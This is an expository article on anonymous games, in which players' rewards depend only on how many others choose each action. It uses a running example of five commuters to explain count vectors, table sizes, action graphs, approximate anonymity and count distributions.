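# Anonymous games: learning when rewards depend only on how many players choose each action

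## What makes a game anonymous

In an anonymous game, each player's reward depends on the player's own choice and on how many other players make each choice, but not on who makes it. Road traffic is the standard example. A driver's time on a bridge depends on how many other cars are on it, not on whose cars they are. Economists have studied such games since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers who study learning have taken an interest in them, because a player in an anonymous game has far less to learn. With N players and k possible actions, the group can act in k^N ways, and in a general game each of them could bring a player a different reward. In an anonymous game, the player can group together all the cases in which the player's own action and the number of others choosing each action are the same.

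### Players, rewards and equilibrium

Suppose five commuters, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve, drive into town every morning by the bridge, the tunnel or the ring road. Each commuter is a *player* and each road is an *action*. A *joint action* is the full list of who takes which road, and there are 3^5 = 243 of them. A player's *reward table* lists their reward for every joint action. Here the reward is minus the length of the drive in minutes, which depends on the traffic as follows.

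| Other commuters on the same road | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Tunnel | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Ring road | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Two of the five commuters also have preferences about the route. Ben hates tunnels, so any drive through the tunnel feels ten minutes longer to him. Chloe likes the view from the ring road, so its 25 minutes feel like 18 to her. The other three care only about travel time.

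Suppose Ana and Ben take the bridge, Dev and Eve take the tunnel, and Chloe takes the ring road. Ana's drive takes 15 minutes. It would take 22 in the tunnel, where she would be the third car, and 25 on the ring road, so the bridge is her *best response*, the action with the highest reward given what the others are doing. No one else would gain by switching either. Dev and Eve would each go from 17 minutes to 20 by switching to the bridge, Chloe would go from 18 to 20, and Ben has even less reason to move. When no player can gain by switching alone, the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*.

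If Dev also takes the bridge, he and Ana could each save three minutes by moving to the tunnel, and Chloe could save one. This is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* with ε = 3, meaning that no one can gain more than ε by deviating.

Players may also randomise. A *strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and a *pure* strategy puts all the probability on one action. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) showed that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise and care about their expected reward. Such a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

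To explain how five people could reach an equilibrium, the theory of learning in games supposes that they play the same game repeatedly and adjust as they go. Much then depends on what they know. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (Kara and Başar, 2025) considers players who know their own reward tables in advance and only have to work out what the others will do. It also considers players who start without the table and whose rewards vary at random (with the weather, say). After each round, these players see everyone's actions and their own reward, and have to estimate the table from that. A learner can also have less information than this; Chloe might know how long her own drive took but not how the rest of the traffic split.

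### The definition

Write rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the reward of player i who takes action aᵢ while the other players take the actions in the list a₋ᵢ. Kara and Başar call a game anonymous if all players have the same set of actions and

rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = rᵢ(aᵢ, ρ(a₋ᵢ))

for every player i, every joint action and every permutation ρ of the other N − 1 entries. In other words, if the other players trade actions among themselves, player i's reward stays put. Let Ben and Dev trade roads, so that Dev is on the bridge and Ben in the tunnel. Ana still shares the bridge with one other car and still needs 15 minutes.

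A permutation changes which players choose each action, but not how many do. The definition therefore means that a player's reward depends only on their own action and the *count vector*, which lists how many of the other players choose each action. Ana's count vector above is (1, 2, 1) because one other commuter takes the bridge, two take the tunnel, and one takes the ring road. This reduces each commuter's table from 243 entries to 45.

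Players in an anonymous game can have different preferences, and some may like crowds. The trade between Ben and Dev doesn't affect Ana, but it puts Ben in the tunnel, where his drive feels like 27 minutes and he would rather be third on the bridge. Each road has the same number of cars before and after the trade, but only the joint action before it is an equilibrium. The running example in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) is deciding whether to attend an academic conference. The same game can include one researcher who prefers a crowd of 1,000 to a workshop of 20 and likes a meeting of 200 best, and another who ranks the three in the opposite order.

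A game is not anonymous if even one player cares which particular people choose an action, rather than only how many do. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou explicitly exclude your interest in whether your friends will come. If Ben wants to be on whatever road Ana takes, it matters to him whether the other car on the bridge is Ana's or Dev's, even though the count is the same.

A game can be perfectly fair and still not be anonymous. In *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, Ham (2013) constructs a three-player game in which every position is equally good, but each player's payoff depends on which of the other two chooses an action. When player 1 chooses *a*, they get 7 if only player 2 chooses *b*, and 3 if only player 3 does.

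Rewards can still be made to depend on who the players are. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou allow players to come in a few types, such as colleagues, students and big shots, with rewards that depend on how many players of each type choose each action. Ana could be the only member of her type. They also describe a way to make any game anonymous, which is to have each player name an identity as part of their action and punish anyone who doesn't name their own. The counts then reveal who did what, but the number of actions grows with the number of players. With our five commuters, three roads become fifteen actions. Anonymity is therefore a real restriction, and a useful one, only when there are few actions.

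### Two players, and matching pennies

Every two-player game with a common action set is anonymous, because each player has only one opponent and counting how many opponents chose each action reveals what that opponent did. If the action sets differ in size, Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008) point out in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium* that dummy actions can make them the same size. Anonymity doesn't shrink the reward table in a two-player game, which has k² entries either way when each player has k actions. The saving starts at three players, where each player's table shrinks from eight entries to six if everyone has two actions.

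Still, the two-player case is good for counterexamples. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to show the other side, so there is no pure equilibrium, and anonymity doesn't guarantee one. Larger games can also lack one. Goldberg and Turchetta (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, construct a three-player anonymous game with two actions whose only equilibrium has all three players randomising, choosing the first action with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.53 and 0.21.

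Goldberg and Turchetta define several stricter conditions. An anonymous game is *symmetric* if all players have the same reward table, meaning that rᵢ(a, x) = rⱼ(a, x) for all players i and j, every action a and every count vector x. The commuters' game would be symmetric if Ben didn't mind tunnels and Chloe didn't care about the view. An anonymous game is *self-anonymous* if a player's reward stays the same when that player trades actions with someone else. The reward then depends only on the overall totals, with the player's own action included. The commuters' game is not self-anonymous, because Ana cares whether she is the one on the bridge. An election in which all votes have equal weight is self-anonymous if voters care only about the result.

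Self-anonymity does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, yet it is self-anonymous, because one player wins when the total is two of a kind and the other wins when it is one of each. Symmetry does guarantee a pure equilibrium, at least when there are two actions. Let d(x) be the advantage of the first action over the second when x other players choose the first.

- If d(0) ≤ 0, there is an equilibrium with everyone on the second action.
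- If d(x) is positive for every x up to N − 1, there is one with everyone on the first.
- Otherwise, take the smallest x at which d(x) ≤ 0, and put x players on the first action and the rest on the second. Those on the first see x − 1 others there and, since d(x − 1) > 0, want to stay. Those on the second see x players on the first and have no reason to join them.

The argument works only if all players share the same function d, which the two players in matching pennies do not. There must also be only two actions. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but has three actions and no pure equilibrium. A game that is both symmetric and self-anonymous always has a pure equilibrium, because in any given joint action all players get the same reward, so none can gain by deviating from the joint action with the highest reward.

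Nash showed that symmetric games always have an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, possibly a random one. Anonymous games don't always have one. Brandt and colleagues give a three-player example in which the only equilibrium has two players choosing one action and the third choosing the other. So, in general, one can't solve an anonymous game by looking for a single strategy for everyone to use.

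These names vary across the literature. Ham uses "weakly anonymous" for what we call anonymous, and "anonymous" for what we call self-anonymous.

### Anonymous rewards and hidden identities

A game can be anonymous in this sense even when the players know each other. The five commuters may recognise each other's cars and wave, but their game is still anonymous because this doesn't affect anyone's reward. If Ben wants to follow Ana, the game is not anonymous, even if he can't make out her car in the fog.

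Game theorists also use "anonymous" in its everyday sense, mostly when they write about cooperation in repeated games. The classic folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates, so it seems to matter whether the others can tell who deviated. *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* (Yoon, 1999) describes a punishment scheme that picks out the right player even in an anonymous environment, and concludes that anonymity alone doesn't reduce the scope for cooperation. That work is about whether deviators can be identified, and it doesn't restrict the form of the reward table.

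If rewards are anonymous, the only traffic data Ana needs to fill in her reward table is how many drivers take each route, which a roadside counter can record without reading number plates. Knowing that Ben never takes the tunnel could still help her predict tomorrow's traffic.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematical model began with a traffic problem. While working on a doctorate in mathematics, approved in 1969, David Schmeidler had a second job on a team that advised on transport in Tel Aviv, and he included the problem in his dissertation. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended Nash's theorem to a continuum of players, each too small to affect anyone else. When a player's reward depends only on the player's own action and on how the whole population divides among the actions, there is always an equilibrium in pure strategies. A large population can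 split between actions instead of each player choosing at random. In a mass version of matching pennies, for example, half of each side shows heads and half shows tails, and nobody gains by switching.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, give two reasons why commuters might plausibly end up in equilibrium. The first is that all commuters have to guess the same thing, the distribution of traffic. The second, which the researchers consider more important, is that traffic is much the same from one day to the next. They also report an objection that Lloyd Shapley raised in the early 1970s. If infinitely many drivers choose independently, the set of drivers on the bridge may have no well-defined size, which would leave everyone's reward undefined. Their repair gives every set of players a size, but it guarantees only ε-equilibria. The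 problem doesn't arise with a finite number of players.

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, returned to games with a finite number of players and let their tastes differ. In these games a player's reward depends only on how many players choose the same action and never rises with that number, as with the five commuters. A pure equilibrium always exists, but players may not reach it if they take turns moving to their best response. With three players and three actions, they can cycle through six joint actions forever, although they almost surely leave the cycle if the order of moves is random. Blonski (1999), in *Anonymous games with binary actions*, studied games with two actions, both for populations of identical players and for populations whose players differ.

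*Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) studies games whose players are "semi-anonymous": they have types, and rewards depend on the proportions of opponents in each combination of type and action. With many such players, the equilibria of the simultaneous game survive even if people move one after another, talk beforehand or revise their choices. An earlier companion draft, *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai, 2001), explains much of the reason. Once everyone's actions are known, almost certainly no player could have gained much by choosing differently, and the chance of an exception falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

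The result requires rewards to change only slightly when the proportions change slightly. Kalai gives a counterexample that resembles the case of Ben and his friend. One expert chooses between two computers, and everybody else wants to match the expert. Treating the expert as a separate type formally satisfies semi-anonymity, but the expert still decides everyone's reward, even as their share of the players shrinks toward zero. In one equilibrium, the others toss coins. Once they see what the expert bought, about half of them want to switch, however many of them there are.

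## Replacing the joint action with counts

Some researchers define anonymous games using permutations, as above, while others use counts. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Chen, Durfee and Orfanou, 2014) calls the count vector a "histogram" and lets a player's reward depend only on the histogram and the player's own action. Kara and Başar found no complete proof in the literature that the two definitions are equivalent, so they wrote one.

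### Why the counts are enough

Suppose first that player i's reward is a function gᵢ(aᵢ, x) of their own action aᵢ and the count vector x. If the other players trade actions, x doesn't change, so the reward doesn't either.

For the converse, suppose that trades among the other players never change player i's reward. We need to show that any two lists of opponents' actions with the same counts give player i the same reward. Here are two lists that Ana might face, both with the count vector (1, 2, 1).

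| | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | bridge | ring road | tunnel | tunnel |
| Tuesday | tunnel | tunnel | ring road | bridge |

We can pair each driver on Monday's list with someone who takes the same road on Tuesday: Ben with Eve, Chloe with Dev, Dev with Ben, and Eve with Chloe. Each road has the same number of drivers on both days, so the pairing includes everyone exactly once. It is therefore a permutation that turns Monday's list into Tuesday's, and by assumption it doesn't change Ana's reward. The same argument works for any two lists with equal counts, so each action aᵢ and count vector x determine a single reward, which we write as the function gᵢ(aᵢ, x).

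No summary shorter than the count vector works for every anonymous game. Two lists with different counts aren't permutations of each other, so the definition allows them to bring completely different rewards. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, points out that one more commuter on a route can move a payoff from one end of its range to the other. Ana therefore can't work out the reward for three cars on the bridge from the rewards for two and four unless she knows more about traffic.

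### How many entries are left

To find the number of count vectors, lay out the N − 1 other players as a row of dots and use k − 1 bars to separate the actions. Ana's count vector (1, 2, 1) becomes

• | • • | •

Every arrangement of dots and bars gives one count vector, and every count vector gives one arrangement. The row has (N − 1) + (k − 1) = N + k − 2 places, and choosing an arrangement means choosing k − 1 of them for the bars. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. There are then C(N + k − 2, k − 1) count vectors, and since the player can combine each of them with any of k actions, the reward table has

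k · C(N + k − 2, k − 1)

entries. For the five commuters this is 3 · C(6, 2) = 3 · 15 = 45.

| Players (N) | Actions (k) | Joint actions (k^N) | Entries in one player's count table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 45 |
| 21 | 3 | about 10^10 | 693 |
| 100 | 3 | about 5 × 10^47 | 15,150 |
| 100 | 10 | 10^100 | about 3.9 × 10^13 |

With three actions, the tables stay small even for a hundred players, but with ten actions they do not. At eight bytes per entry, the table in the last row takes up about 310 terabytes for a single player. Someone who learned one new entry every second would need more than a million years to fill it.

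For a fixed number of actions, the table still grows polynomially with the number of players. Its size is roughly proportional to N^(k−1), as Chen and colleagues note. Each of the N players has one such table, so the whole game takes on the order of N^k numbers, the figure given in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008), compared with N · k^N for a general game. But with ten actions, one player's table grows roughly as N^9, so doubling a large population makes it about 500 times as long. If the number of actions grows along with the number of players, the growth isn't polynomial. When the two numbers are equal, adding one player and one action makes the table roughly four times as long.

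The saving is also small when there are few players, however many actions they have. A count vector x stands for

(N − 1)! / (x₁! x₂! ⋯ x_k!)

different lists of opponents' actions, which is never more than (N − 1)!. In a three-player game, counting can therefore at best halve the table.

In larger games, some count vectors stand for far more lists than others. If Ana shares three roads with 20 other drivers, the vector (20, 0, 0), with everybody else on the bridge, stands for one list, while (7, 7, 6) stands for about 133 million. One morning's drive with counts (7, 7, 6) gives her the reward for all of those lists.

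Leaving the observing player out of the count vector also makes the table smaller. If Ana arranged her table by the counts of all five commuters, herself included, there would be C(7, 2) = 21 count vectors and 63 entries. Eighteen of those entries would be meaningless, since they would give her reward for driving on a road that nobody is on. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) removes the observing player from the counts, among several other changes, in software for symmetric games, where one table serves all players. The software can search for equilibria in a 100-player game with three actions without shrinking the game first.

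Count tables were in use well before that. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of research that builds games from data or simulations, traces them to 2002 under the name "heuristic payoff tables". These tables are typically incomplete because researchers have payoffs for only some of the possible cases.

### Two kinds of frequency

When players count actions, "frequency" can mean two things. It can be the share of players who choose an action in one round, such as the half of the other drivers who took the bridge this morning. It can also be how often a particular count vector has occurred over many rounds. For example, on 30 of the last 100 mornings, one of the other drivers took the bridge, two took the tunnel and one took the ring road.

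If Ana knows only the average shares over many rounds, she can't tell how often each count vector occurred. Suppose a fifth car jams the bridge, so that the drive takes 60 minutes instead of 30. In the town of Evenford, two of the other four commuters take the bridge every morning and two take the tunnel. In Herdford, all four take the bridge on half of the mornings and the tunnel on the other half, and Ana can't predict which. In both towns, half of the other commuters take the bridge on average.

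| Ana's average drive | Bridge | Tunnel | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenford | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Herdford | 35 | 22 | 25 |

Ana should take the bridge in Evenford and the tunnel in Herdford. If she tracked only the average shares, she would take the bridge in both.

Kara and Başar have their players record how often each whole count vector occurs, weighted by round. This record is a *count belief*, an estimate of how likely each count vector is in the next round. Ana's has 15 probabilities, while the average shares are only three numbers. Without the jam, she doesn't need the longer record, because each additional car on the bridge adds the same five minutes to her drive, and her average drive over the bridge is 20 minutes in both towns.

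### Shorter summaries

With two actions, the count vector reduces to a single number, because if x of the other players choose the first action, the remaining N − 1 − x choose the second. The table then has 2N entries. For a hundred players, that is 200 entries, compared with about 10^30 joint actions.

A single number can also be enough when there are many actions, if the actions are quantities and only their total matters. Suppose 100 firms each deliver from 0 to 9 whole truckloads of gravel, and the price depends on the total delivered. Each firm needs to know only the total from the other 99, which lies between 0 and 891. Its table therefore has 10 × 892 = 8,920 entries, compared with 39 trillion in the count table. Economists call this an *aggregative game*, a concept that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1970.

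The total is enough only because the gravel is interchangeable. The total is eight truckloads whether two firms deliver four each or one delivers eight and the other none. If buyers paid more when many firms were delivering, these two cases would bring different prices, and the firms would need the counts again. Anonymous games are also aggregative if the total can be a list of numbers. Each player contributes a list with a 1 for their chosen action and a 0 for every other action, and adding up the other players' lists gives the count vector.

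The commuters can save entries in a different way, because Ana's travel time on each road depends only on how many others take that road. If she takes the bridge, for example, it makes no difference how the drivers who aren't on the bridge divide between the tunnel and the ring road. Her 45 entries therefore reduce to the 15 in the table of travel times at the start.

Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat (2011), in *Action-Graph Games*, turn this into a general method. They draw each action as a node and add an arrow from one action to another if the number of players on the first affects the reward from the second. An action can have an arrow to itself, as the bridge does. To play, everyone puts a token on a node at the same time, and a player's reward depends on the chosen node and on the number of tokens on each node with an arrow into it. If no action has more than I incoming arrows, the number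 of entries is at most

k · C(N − 1 + I, I).

For the commuters, I = 1, which gives 3 · C(5, 1) = 15.

One example is a job market in which people choose one of three fields and one of four levels of education, or stop after high school, which makes 13 actions. The value of a degree depends on at most five counts: how many others have the same degree, how many have one at the same level in each related field, and how many have one in the same field a level higher or a level lower. With 20 people, the full count table would have about 1.8 billion entries, while the action graph would need at most 552,552.

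Sometimes a player needs only the sum of several counts, not each count. In another of their examples, players decide whether to open a coffee shop and in which block of a city. Each player's reward depends on how many competitors are in the same block, in the surrounding blocks, and further away. Jiang and colleagues represent these sums with extra nodes that add up the tokens on other nodes and that no player can choose. With 30 blocks and 20 players, the three counts require 46,200 entries, while a table of full counts would have about 6 × 10^14. Traffic on a road network has a similar structure, since a driver's travel time depends on the total load on each link of the route.

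In the basic version of an action graph, everyone who chooses an action has the same reward function, so Ben, who hates tunnels, can't have his own rewards for taking one. Jiang and colleagues therefore give each player their own copy of every action. For each action, a summing node counts how many players chose any copy of it. Ben's copy of the tunnel can then have its own rewards, while he still counts as one car to everyone else.

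An action graph can represent any game, including games in which identities matter, but in the worst case it is as long as the full list of joint actions. Making it shorter requires knowing which arrows to leave out, and a player who starts out knowing nothing about the rewards may not know that. Ana can see from a map that the ring road doesn't cross the river, but it is much less obvious which degrees compete with each other in the job market.

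### Longer summaries: types of players

Suppose Dev likes driving behind Ana, and being on her road makes up for four extra minutes in the car. The total counts no longer determine his reward, which also depends on which road Ana takes. His table now needs an entry for each combination of his 3 choices, Ana's 3 choices and the C(5, 2) = 10 count vectors for Ben, Chloe and Eve. That gives 90 entries, twice as many as before but still far fewer than the 243 joint actions.

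Dev is treating Ana as a *type* of her own, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's extension of anonymous games allows. Types can also be large groups, such as lorries and cars, or buyers and sellers. Each type has its own count vector, and the player needs an entry for every combination of them. If a player has m₁ opponents of the first type, m₂ of the second and so on, up to T types, the table has

k · C(m₁ + k − 1, k − 1) · C(m₂ + k − 1, k − 1) ⋯ C(m_T + k − 1, k − 1)

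entries. With one type this is the earlier formula, since m₁ = N − 1. If every opponent is a separate type, each factor equals k and the table is back to k^N entries.

Adding a second type of opponent can make the table much larger. A driver with three roads and 20 opponents needs 693 entries if all the opponents are alike. If ten of them drive lorries and ten drive cars, the driver needs 3 · 66 · 66 = 13,068. Some differences don't divide players into a few types. A radio receiver suffers more interference from a nearby transmitter than from a distant one, so if all the transmitters are at different distances, each is its own type.

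### Games that are almost anonymous

Dev could also ignore his liking for Ana and use the 45-entry table anyway. How much reward he could lose depends on how far his real rewards are from anonymous ones.

One way to make a reward anonymous is to average it over all the ways in which the opponents could trade actions:

r̃ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = the average of rᵢ(aᵢ, ρ(a₋ᵢ)) over all (N − 1)! permutations ρ.

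Permuting the opponents' actions before averaging only reorders the rewards being averaged. This leaves r̃ᵢ unchanged, so by the proof above it depends only on player i's own action and the counts.

Now suppose that the averaging changes no reward by more than δ, for any player and any joint action. Take a Nash equilibrium of the averaged game and let one player consider a deviation. Expected rewards in the two games are averages of table entries with the same probabilities, so they differ by at most δ as well. It follows that

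real reward from deviating
≤ averaged reward from deviating + δ
≤ averaged reward in equilibrium + δ
≤ real reward in equilibrium + 2δ.

The middle step holds because no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium of the averaged game. That equilibrium is therefore a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the real game. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove a slightly more general result for pure strategies: if the rewards in any two games differ by at most δ, an ε-equilibrium of one is a (2δ + ε)-equilibrium of the other.

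In Dev's case, only the four-minute bonus depends on the other commuters' identities. If x of the four others are on his road, Ana is among them in x/4 of the permutations, so the average bonus is x minutes. The real bonus is 4 minutes if Ana is there and 0 if she isn't. The real and average bonuses differ most, by three minutes, when Ana is the only other driver on his road or when everyone except Ana is on it. With δ = 3, Dev can gain at most six minutes by deviating from an equilibrium of the averaged game.

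He may gain much less. In the equilibrium from before, Ana and Ben take the bridge, Dev and Eve take the tunnel, and Chloe takes the ring road. This is still an equilibrium of the averaged game, in which the tunnel feels like 16 minutes to Dev and the bridge would feel like 18. With his real rewards, the tunnel takes 17 minutes and the bridge would feel like 20 − 4 = 16, so he gains one minute by joining Ana.

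Adding more traffic doesn't solve this problem. With N players, averaging changes Dev's bonus by up to 4 · (1 − 1/(N − 1)) minutes, which approaches four as N grows. The same happens in Kalai's example of the expert whose computer everyone wants to match, where δ approaches the full value of a match and the bound is useless. The bound is much more useful when there are many people and the differences between them are small. If each other car on the road adds between 4.8 and 5.2 minutes, depending on who drives it, then δ is at most 0.4, and nobody can gain more than 48 seconds.

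Averaging doesn't always give the closest anonymous game. For each action and count vector, one could instead take the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards that the permutations produce. Whenever one, two or three others are on Dev's road, his real bonus is either 0 or 4, so the midpoint is 2. This lowers δ from three minutes to two and the bound from six minutes to four.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it is based on differences in rewards, while equilibria depend only on the gains from deviating. Suppose Eve worries whenever Ana drives over the bridge, and the worry is as bad as eight extra minutes in the car, whichever road Eve takes. Averaging changes her reward by up to six minutes, so the bound allows a gain of twelve. But Eve can't affect Ana's route, so her worry is the same before and after she deviates, in both the real game and the averaged one. The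 two games therefore have exactly the same equilibria. Candogan and colleagues call a part of the reward like Eve's worry "nonstrategic". *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) avoids the problem by measuring the distance between two games as the largest difference in what a player gains by deviating, which is zero in Eve's case. If that distance is d, an equilibrium of one game is a d-Nash equilibrium of the other.

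There is less research on approximate symmetry than one might expect. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) requires payoffs to match exactly and leaves a general treatment of approximate symmetries to future work. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow approximate symmetry, but they average over players as well as permutations, so they measure the distance to a symmetric game, in which everyone has the same reward function. The original commuters' game is perfectly anonymous, so δ is zero, but by their measure it is eight minutes away from symmetry, because Ben's dislike of the tunnel lowers his reward by ten minutes and the average reward across commuters by two.

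In return, all players can share a single strategy. Yardim and He tested this in two simulated games, a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 players and an epidemic model with 1,000 players who choose between isolating and going out. In both, individual rewards differed from the average by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning one strategy for everyone soon left players with little to gain by deviating. Learning a separate strategy for each player could in principle have done better, because it can account for individual tastes, but it had trouble converging. The researchers made these games by adding modest individual differences to standard symmetric ones, so the results don't show how a shared strategy would fare among players who want very different things.

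## Expected rewards when the other players randomise

A count table gives Ana her reward once she knows how many drivers are on each road, but she has to choose a road before she sees the traffic. If the others randomise, she can only compare the expected reward from each road. The other four commuters can choose roads in 3^4 = 81 ways, so she could go through every case. With 99 other commuters, there would be more than 10^47 cases. Counting the drivers on each road shortens this calculation as well as the reward table.

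### The count distribution

Suppose that each opponent j chooses action a with probability pⱼ(a), independently of the others. The *count distribution* μ gives the probability of each count vector. To find μ(x), take every list of opponents' actions with the counts x, multiply the probabilities within each list, and add up the results. A player's expected reward from action a is then

R(a) = Σₓ r(a, x) · μ(x).

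Kara and Başar prove that this equals the usual expected reward, which is a sum over all lists. If we group the lists by their counts, all the lists in a group give the same reward, so only the group's total probability matters. Each player has their own count distribution because the counts leave that player out. Ana's, for example, depends on the strategies of Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve.

Statisticians call μ a *Poisson multinomial distribution*, or a *Poisson binomial distribution* if there are only two actions. Lin, Wang and Hong (2022), in *The Poisson Multinomial Distribution and Its Applications in Voting Theory*, compare it to throwing balls into bins when each ball has its own chances of landing in each bin. If these chances are the same for every ball, μ is the ordinary multinomial distribution.

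The paper's worked example is an election with four voters and three candidates, the same size as Ana's problem. Its numbers also suit the commuters quite well.

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability that all four take the bridge is 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.016. There are four ways for one of them to take the bridge and three the tunnel, and the probabilities of these add up to 0.0236. The count vector (2, 1, 1) can occur in twelve ways, so its probability is a sum of twelve terms.

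### Adding one opponent at a time

It is quicker to start with empty roads and add the drivers one by one. Let fⱼ(x) be the probability that the first j opponents have the counts x, and let eₐ be the vector with a 1 for action a and a 0 for every other action. If opponent j chooses a, the earlier opponents must have the counts x − eₐ. Therefore

fⱼ(x) = Σₐ pⱼ(a) · fⱼ₋₁(x − eₐ).

The calculation starts from f₀(0, …, 0) = 1, and any vector with a negative count has probability zero. After all N − 1 opponents have been included, f is the count distribution.

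With Chloe alone, the three possible count vectors have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Adding Dev gives six.

| Counts (bridge, tunnel, ring road) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.5 · 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.1 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.1 | 0.38 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.2 · 0.2 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.2 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.3 · 0.7 | 0.21 |

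After Eve joins, the probability that each road has one driver is 0.4 · 0.20 + 0.5 · 0.38 + 0.1 · 0.12 = 0.282. This sum covers all six ways to place three drivers on three roads with one on each. After Ben joins, the most likely count vector is (2, 1, 1), with probability about 0.25.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2006) introduced this dynamic program for games represented as action graphs. The previous algorithm for those games took time exponential in the number of players. The dynamic program works because the players randomise independently and each adds one to the count for their chosen action, whatever the others do.

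At each step, the program takes every count vector of the opponents so far and adds one more opponent in k ways. Over all the steps this comes to

k · C(N + k − 2, k)

multiplications. Ana needs 60. With a hundred players and three actions, it takes just under 500,000, which a computer does in an instant. With ten actions, it takes about 390 trillion, so the program runs into the same trouble as the count table. For two actions the formula reduces to N(N − 1), in line with the order of N² operations that Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, gives for this case. Checking whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium takes N times as long, because every player needs a count distribution.

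We can often shorten the calculation by merging all actions that don't affect the reward in question, as Jiang and colleagues do. To work out her time on the bridge, Ana can count both the tunnel and the ring road as "elsewhere". She then needs only 20 multiplications to get the following distribution.

| Others on the bridge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.312 | 0.430 | 0.188 | 0.016 |
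| Ana's drive in minutes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Her expected drive over the bridge is 19 minutes. The same method gives 17 minutes for the tunnel, and the ring road always takes 25, so she should take the tunnel.

If all opponents use the same strategy p, there is no need to add them one at a time. Every list with the counts x then has the same probability, so μ(x) is that probability times the number of such lists:

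μ(x) = (N − 1)! / (x₁! ⋯ x_k!) · p(1)^x₁ ⋯ p(k)^x_k.

If the players fall into a few groups, and everyone in a group uses the same strategy, Jiang and colleagues apply this formula within each group and then combine the results.

Another way to see the dynamic program is as multiplying out brackets. Write B, T and R for the roads and multiply

(0.1B + 0.2T + 0.7R)(0.5B + 0.2T + 0.3R)(0.4B + 0.5T + 0.1R)(0.8B + 0.1T + 0.1R).

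The coefficient of B²TR is the probability of the count vector (2, 1, 1), and the dynamic program finds it by multiplying the brackets together one at a time. Lin and colleagues instead evaluate the whole product at a grid of complex numbers and recover the coefficients with a fast Fourier transform. They wrote in 2022 that no efficient algorithm was available, although game theorists had known the dynamic program for more than fifteen years. For 20 opponents and five actions, the Fourier method's grid has 21^4 = 194,481 points, each requiring a product of 20 factors, whereas the dynamic program takes only 212,520 multiplications in total.

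Multiplying the brackets in a different order gives the same result, so, as Liu points out, two opponents can swap strategies without changing the count distribution. But a polynomial can be split into such factors in only one way, apart from their order, so someone who knew Ana's count distribution exactly could work out the four strategies in the table above, though not which opponent uses which.

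### What an average loses

The expected number of drivers on a road is much easier to find, because it is the sum of the drivers' probabilities of taking that road. For the bridge it is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8. Ana could try to avoid the remaining work by using only these averages.

Liu gives a small example in which this fails. Two opponents each choose action A with some probability. In one case both probabilities are 1/2, and in the other they are 1 and 0.

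| | Both toss a coin | One always chooses A, the other never does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number choosing A | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody does | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance that exactly one does | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance that both do | 1/4 | 0 |

Suppose Ana is hosting a card game that needs three players, and action A is coming to her house. She gets a reward of 1 if the game takes place and 0 otherwise. If Ben and Chloe each toss a coin to decide whether to come, her expected reward is 1/4. If Ben always comes and Chloe never does, it is 0. The average number of guests is one in both cases. If Ana used that average to look up her reward, she would get 0 both times, which is wrong for the first case.

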